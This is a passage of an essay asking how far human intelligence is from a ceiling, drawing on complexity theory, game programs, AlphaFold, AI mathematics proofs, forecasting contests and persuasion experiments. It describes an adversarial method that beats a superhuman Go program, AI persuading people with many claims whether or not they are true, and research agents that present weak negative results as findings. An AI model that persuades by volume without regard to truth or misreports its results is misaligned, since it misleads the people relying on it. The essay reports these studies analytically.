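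So the physical limits allow far more computation than a human brain performs, even if Carlsmith's estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand. They don't show how much better anything could think with the extra computation.

### Why a larger mind is slower to coordinate

No signal can travel faster than light, which is about three million times as fast as a signal in the fastest nerve fibres. Those fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, and many fibres in the brain are much slower. A nerve signal therefore takes at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine that signalled with light could be 450 kilometres wide and still send a signal from one side to the other as quickly as a brain does.

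Signal delays matter more when a machine's parts are faster. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to travel the width of the Earth. If the parts of a planet-sized machine thought a million times as fast as people, waiting for a reply from the far side would be like a person waiting nearly a day. Even in Lloyd's laptop, each bit could flip billions of times before a signal crossed the case. The parts of a very large, fast mind would therefore have to work independently most of the time. That suits problems that can be divided into separate pieces, but not a long argument in which each step depends on the one before.

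### Problems that outgrow any computer

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Keith Adams (2026) considers this theory a more reliable guide to what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence.

Suppose you have 50 numbers, each 20 digits long, and want to know which of them add up to a given total. Each number is either included or left out, so there are 2^50 selections, about 10^15. A computer that checks a billion selections a second would take 13 days to try them all. Each extra number doubles the work. A million is about 2^20, so a computer a million times as fast could try every selection from only 70 numbers in the same 13 days.

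| If the work grows in proportion to | A million times more computing handles a problem |
|---|---|
| the size | a million times as large |
| the square of the size | a thousand times as large |
| 2 to the power of the size | about 20 elements larger |

But the table describes particular methods, and someone may think of a better one. For example, we can split the 50 numbers into two groups of 25, each with only about 34 million possible selections. We then list the total of each selection, sort both lists, and look for one total from each that together make the target. An ordinary computer can do this in seconds. This method saves more time than making the computer a million times faster, and the work doubles with every two extra numbers instead of every one.

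It still doubles, however. The problem belongs to a large family, called NP-complete, whose answers are easy to check once found. A fast method for every case of one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, but most experts believe it, and if they are right, a superintelligence could not find one either.

A stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, is roughly that the work for some of these problems must multiply with each added element. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations that AI systems have produced. If one of them were correct, the work would grow more slowly than most experts expect, though perhaps still too fast for large problems.

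Even a computer as fast as physics allows couldn't keep up with growth like this. Modern encryption often uses 256-bit keys. If the ultimate laptop tried a different key with every operation, it would need about 7 × 10^18 years to try them all, some 500 million times the age of the universe. A quantum search would reduce the number of steps to about its square root, but doubling the key length would cancel the gain.

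### Why hard problems leave room for better thinkers

The writer Ramez Naam has used computational complexity to argue against an intelligence explosion. He says the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size, so a machine with far more computing power could solve only slightly larger ones. He adds that designing a better mind is probably one of these problems. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replies that the argument depends on several assumptions, most of them doubtful.

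Complexity results usually describe how hard it is to find an exact answer in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Yet mathematicians have found the shortest route through a set of 85,900 points. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's towns and cities that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible, which is close enough for a delivery company's purposes.

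Naam's example was protein folding, and some versions of that problem are exponentially hard. AlphaFold later predicted the shapes of most proteins well without searching through every possible shape. Natural proteins are easier than the worst case because evolution favoured chains that fold reliably.

People can also change the problem. Branwen notes that spies rarely break a good code with mathematics. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the American National Security Agency steals encryption keys, taps cables and tampers with computers while they are being shipped.

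Small advantages can also have large effects. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was about 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game. If there were no draws, it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Slightly better decisions would also add up in other contests with many steps, such as trading or war, and can make victory nearly certain. But this effect depends on having an opponent. Someone slightly ahead of a rival in the search for a new drug would only find the same drug a little sooner.

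Branwen's most useful point for judging how close humans are to the limit is a parable about two roundworms with 302 neurons each. One argues that finding the best route through a maze is exponentially hard, so a creature with thousands of neurons could hardly do better than a worm. Complexity theory supports the premise equally well for worms and humans, but it can't by itself show that humans are near the limit, because the same reasoning would have put the worm there.

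One of his critics, commenting in a LessWrong discussion also called *Complexity no bar to AI*, reasonably argues that a problem's complexity is still a decent guide to its difficulty, especially for typical cases and approximate answers. For example, sorting a list is easy in theory and in practice, while simulating large quantum systems exactly seems hard in both. On problems where even good approximations are hard to find, a much better mind may do only slightly better than we do.

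### Whether progress would level off near humans

Genewein and colleagues list fundamental limits on any superintelligence: physical laws, the real time experiments take, the difficulty of moving and shaping matter, incomplete knowledge, complexity, and the incompleteness of mathematics. They admit the list doesn't settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

Genewein and colleagues also list advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve. Such minds can take in several books in seconds, think faster on better hardware and hold much more in working memory. They can move between computers and copy themselves exactly, including everything they have learned. Copies can then pool their experience directly, whereas people have to put theirs into words. If one copy spent a year learning surgery, a million others could have the skill the same day. The paper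 concludes that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems.

Copies help much more with some kinds of work than with others. If 5 per cent of a project has to happen in sequence, a million copies working on the rest can finish the project at most 20 times as fast as one. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among a thousand of them is weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent experts. Genewein and colleagues also mention the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's suggestion that machines able to exchange everything they know might never learn to compress it into general ideas, as humans have to because they communicate so slowly.

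The neurosurgeon Jeffrey Arle argues for diminishing returns in *The Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis* (2025). An asymptote is a level that a curve approaches without reaching. The novelist Hugh Howey had suggested something similar in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, pointing out that the rise in chess programs' ratings has slowed near 3,500.

However, chess itself probably causes much of that slowdown. If perfect play leads to a draw, two nearly perfect programs will draw almost every game, and a small remaining difference in skill will hardly affect their ratings. Howey puts the best humans' ratings at around 3,000. On his figures, the programs would take about 95 per cent of the points against them. He expects machines to level off "at some multiple beyond us", so a limit could still be far above human ability.

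Diminishing returns don't require a ceiling. If every doubling of computing power adds one point to a score, each point takes twice as much computing power as the last, yet the score can rise without limit. Now suppose the maximum score is 100, and every tenfold increase in computing power halves the remaining distance to it. A mind that starts at 20 goes to 60, then 80, then 90. One that starts at 96 goes to 98, then 99, then 99.5. Returns diminish in the same way for both, but the first mind can gain up to 80 points and the second at most 4.

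To place humans near the limit, Arle would therefore have to show that the curve has a maximum for every kind of mind, not just present machines, and that humans are already close to it on the same scale. Genewein and colleagues would need evidence that speed, memory and copying improve results on tasks where people are far from the best possible performance. Searching a bad set of hypotheses faster, for example, would not count.

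Forethought roughly estimates that the best possible learner could reach human-level skill with between 10^4 and 10^10 times less computation than a person uses while growing up. It argues that people spend little of their lives in focused study, that much of what they learn from is poor material, and that evolution produced the brain by blind search under biological constraints. These are good reasons to expect some improvement, but the numbers are guesses. They also cover only the computation needed to reach human level, not how far a learner could go beyond it.

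## Fields where human skill has been surpassed

Forethought's figures for the best possible learner are guesses, but machines already outperform every person in several fields, so the best human performance in those fields was not the ceiling. The distance to the ceiling is usually unknown, because the machines may also be far below it.

### Games where perfect play is known

Checkers is one of the few serious games with a known ceiling. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Using the method described earlier for chess, the team worked backwards to find the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. They then searched forwards from the start until they had shown that each side could always steer the game to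 one of these positions where it had at least a draw. The project began in 1989 and at times used 200 computers.

One human seems to have come close to this ceiling. Marion Tinsley, an American mathematics professor, lost only seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995, by the usual count. Two of those losses were to Schaeffer's program Chinook in a 1992 match, which Tinsley won four games to two with 33 draws. His record may slightly overstate his accuracy, because a mistake loses a game only if the opponent notices it. Even so, a better player would have had very few chances to beat him.

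Programs have so far solved chess only for positions with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings. The resulting tables give each position's outcome under perfect play and the number of moves needed to win, which is 549 in the longest case. These tables let us measure exactly how far a human's play is from the ceiling in those positions.

In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed perfect play for the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook, which textbooks treated as a routine win. The grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat the computer's defence from a position that perfect play wins in 31 moves, but he failed to do it within the 50 moves the rules allowed. After a few weeks of study he tried again and won on the 50th move. Grandmasters had thought they understood this ending until Thompson's computation showed how much better they could have played it.

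### Go and chess

People had studied Go for more than two thousand years when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one in 2016. That version of AlphaGo was still far below what was possible. DeepMind later gave it a rating of 3,739 and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, 5,185. By the usual formula, a lead of 1,446 points means winning more than 99.9 per cent of games.

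Go also has handicaps, which let the weaker player place extra stones on the board before the game starts. In 2018 Ke Jie, then widely considered the strongest human player, received two extra stones against Tencent's program Fine Art and still lost.

Chess programs have improved since Komodo in 2016. The best now have ratings above 3,600, more than 700 points higher than Magnus Carlsen's peak, although programs and people get their ratings from separate pools of opponents.

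Superhuman programs can still have serious weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat it. It won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones that KataGo did not recognise was in danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

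KataGo is far better than people on average, but in some positions it makes mistakes that a human beginner could see. Perfect play would have no such mistakes, so these programs can't be at the ceiling either.

### What players learned from the programs

Human Go players improved after AlphaGo. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to estimate how much each move raised or lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play hardly changed for over 60 years, then rose markedly after 2016. Players also made more moves that had not appeared earlier in the records, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties.

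We now know that Go players had stopped improving well short of what even humans could do. In 2015, though, someone could have cited those decades without improvement as evidence that they were close to the limit, because the best players in several countries had competed for large prizes throughout that time. However, the scores came from KataGo, so a player who had merely memorised a program's favourite openings would also score highly.

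Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. They looked for patterns of activity inside AlphaZero that corresponded to strategic concepts, and kept the concepts that were missing from human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and solved a new set. All four did better on the second set.

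The experiment was small and had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. It is still the closest anyone has come to running the test proposed earlier, in which a better mind tries to teach us, to find out whether some truths are beyond human minds. The grandmasters could learn at least some of AlphaZero's concepts. However, the researchers had discarded any concept that the weaker program couldn't learn, so the result is little evidence about whether AlphaZero also had concepts that people could never learn.

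### Protein structures

Since 1994, researchers have tested methods of predicting protein shapes in a contest called CASP. Organisers send out the chemical sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Entrants may use any software and expert knowledge. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many parts of the protein a prediction places close to their true positions.

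On the hardest proteins, the winning score stayed around 40 for about a decade. The first version of AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and the second reached 87 in 2020, with a median of 92.4 over all proteins. The second version's typical error was about one ångström, which is less than the width of an atom. The next best group's was 2.8 ångströms.

The groups AlphaFold beat were experts using computers, so it surpassed human judgement and human tools combined. Human judgement had been useful before then. In 2011, players of Foldit, a game in which people fold proteins on a screen, took three weeks to find the shape of a viral protein that scientists had failed to work out for more than ten years. But nobody could do that for thousands of proteins.

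The ceiling is close here, unlike in Go. AlphaFold's median score of 92.4 out of 100 leaves less than eight points to gain, and laboratory measurements of the same protein also differ slightly. A much better mind could hardly improve on AlphaFold at this contest, though it might do far better at related problems, such as predicting how proteins move.

### Mathematics

AI has improved faster in mathematics than in almost any other field. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the research institute Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of the original 50. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. The two scores are hard to compare exactly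 because of the corrections, but the corrections can't account for such a large increase.

Mathematicians wrote these problems and knew the answers, so a perfect score can't show that a machine has surpassed them. Open problems, which nobody has solved, are a better test. AI did much worse on these when its resources were limited, solving 2 of 68 from the mathematician Paul Erdős in a FrontierMath run with a fixed budget.

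Such claims need checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing papers. The mathematician who ran the list had marked the problems open because he didn't know of a solution.

The claims of late 2026 are far better supported. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth flow can break down in this way. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*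 (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account that its agents, copies of an AI model working on their own, took 88 hours to find the proof. Translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours.

The proof uses an outside force to drive the fluid, which the prize rules allow. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the Clay Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" but that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had also used AI, claimed a proof without any outside force. They had not yet released a file of numbers needed to check a key step.

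People were already close to solving the forced version. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says everyone agreed that this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on related equations for almost a year. The result is therefore better evidence of AI's speed at mathematics than of its ability to do mathematics that people can't.

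In October OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. If each family came from one problem, the model produced something worth publishing on about one problem in eleven.

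Nobody yet knows how many of these results are correct. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) says about 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean. About half were released without full verification, according to a company representative cited in Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. An independent panel of mathematicians that advised on the release has not endorsed the findings.

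A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread among the whole numbers. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the volunteers and organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it.

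The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks on the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the same statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof. The Clay Institute will consider a prize only after a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it, but an error now seems very unlikely.

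This is stronger evidence of headroom than the Navier–Stokes proof, because many of the best mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis during the previous 167 years. It was still a joint effort. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, which he already understood. Claude then took the argument further than he could follow. Alpöge warned that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

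His work with Claude filled more than 250,000 pages, which would take 25 years to read at five pages an hour for 2,000 hours a year. So for now, mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true without being able to say why. But the first proof of a theorem is often much longer than it needs to be, and people have only just begun to study this one. NPR quotes similar complaints about OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes proof. One mathematician says it is "not written for humans", though he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

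### Forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think chess is a misleading example. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that machines can greatly outperform people in only a few real-world tasks. In other tasks, they say, much of the error comes from chance, which no reasoner can remove, and people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams using simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

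The argument is somewhat persuasive for forecasting. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, given everything anyone could know. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster would say 70 per cent and score 0.21 on average. Someone who says 60 per cent would average 0.22, which is hardly worse.

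But a small difference in score can be valuable. If a ticket that pays £1 when the event happens costs 60p, someone who knows the true chance makes an average profit of 17 per cent.

The limit also depends on what the forecaster can work out. Suppose an expert gives each of a set of events a 70 per cent chance, but half of them really have a 95 per cent chance and the other half 45 per cent. A better reasoner who could use the same news reports to tell the two groups apart would have an average score of about 0.15. The expert would have mistaken a gap in their own understanding for chance. Unlike with a coin toss, nobody can prove that the error in a political forecast is irreducible.

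The website Metaculus runs a seasonal cup in which hundreds of entrants give probabilities for dozens of coming events. In summer 2025 a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth, and an AI system has since won a cup for the first time. These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but not decisively. One cup has so few questions that luck can affect the result. The scoring also rewards entrants who keep their forecasts up to date, and a program can revisit every question every day. Most human entrants work alone, while the prediction was mainly about trained teams.

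The evidence on persuasion is much more detailed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with the changes after a chat unrelated to politics.

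| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 human expert debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. None of the 318 individual estimates for human persuaders was above the AI's average.

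In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a company that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by about 7p compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

These results show that even expert humans were not near the limit of persuasion in text conversations. They don't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and someone who gives 50p to a children's charity may be glad to have done it. In a follow-up five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

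The experiments also show that the AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its messages. It wrote about 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, though whether the claims were true didn't seem to matter much. The limits cut the AI's claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

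So the AI won by saying more, not by choosing better arguments. In a slow exchange of short messages, the coached debaters were as good as the AI. That is compatible with people being near the limit there but doesn't show that they are, since two equal players can both be far below perfect, like evenly matched beginners at chess.

### Open-ended research

Science also requires people to decide what to investigate and to notice when an approach has failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two papers submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet public. An AI agent received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, computing time for experiments and full internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would any other submission.

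They rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. The agents then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automatic reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing the design, and no automatic review recommended acceptance.

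Both agents finished with time to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so more speed would not have helped. They could not tell whether a result was good enough or what to do if it wasn't. In the terms used earlier for scientific method, they could carry out tests but were poor at choosing them.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote the paper, and the result fits their view of AI. But the marks were too low for a slight bias to explain, and the team released its materials so that others can judge. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. For now, the best people remain ahead in this kind of work, so it provides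 no direct evidence of how much better than people anything could be.

### Better judgement or more searching

Machines that have surpassed people in a field may think better, or they may only think faster, remember more and search through more possibilities. If intelligence is defined without speed and memory, as Chollet defines it, only better thinking counts as evidence about the ceiling.

Game programs let us separate the two, because their designers can switch off the search. AlphaGo Zero normally uses a neural network to suggest promising moves and then examines how the game might continue. DeepMind also tested the network alone, playing the move it rated highest without looking ahead. Its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, well below the version that beat Lee. The network alone therefore played like a strong human, and adding search made it superhuman. But this comparison somewhat understates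 the network's ability, since human professionals look ahead too.

Search alone is not enough either. In a match of 1,000 chess games that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and the program Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, so its advantage must have come from choosing better positions to examine and evaluating them more accurately. The experiment by Schut and colleagues suggests that some of what it had learned was new to grandmasters.

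Mathematicians disagree about which of these explains AI's recent proofs. The Week's *Proof* quotes a writer in Wired who says OpenAI attacked the Navier–Stokes problem "with brute force". The company used about 10,000 agents. If they all ran for the full 88 hours, they did about 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year.

Yet the agents could not have found the proof by literal brute force, because 10,000 agents trying every option could search only a few steps further than one, and the proof fills 166 pages. They must have been good at recognising which steps were worth trying. They may have been no better at this than a good mathematician, but they could do it far more often. People also contributed. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the work of mathematicians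 and AI models together.

Limits like those Hackenburg and colleagues put on their AI could help test whether an AI's success in mathematics comes from faster searching. One could give mathematicians and an AI the same unsolved problems, the same books and the same small number of attempts. If the AI still solved more problems, faster searching couldn't be the explanation.
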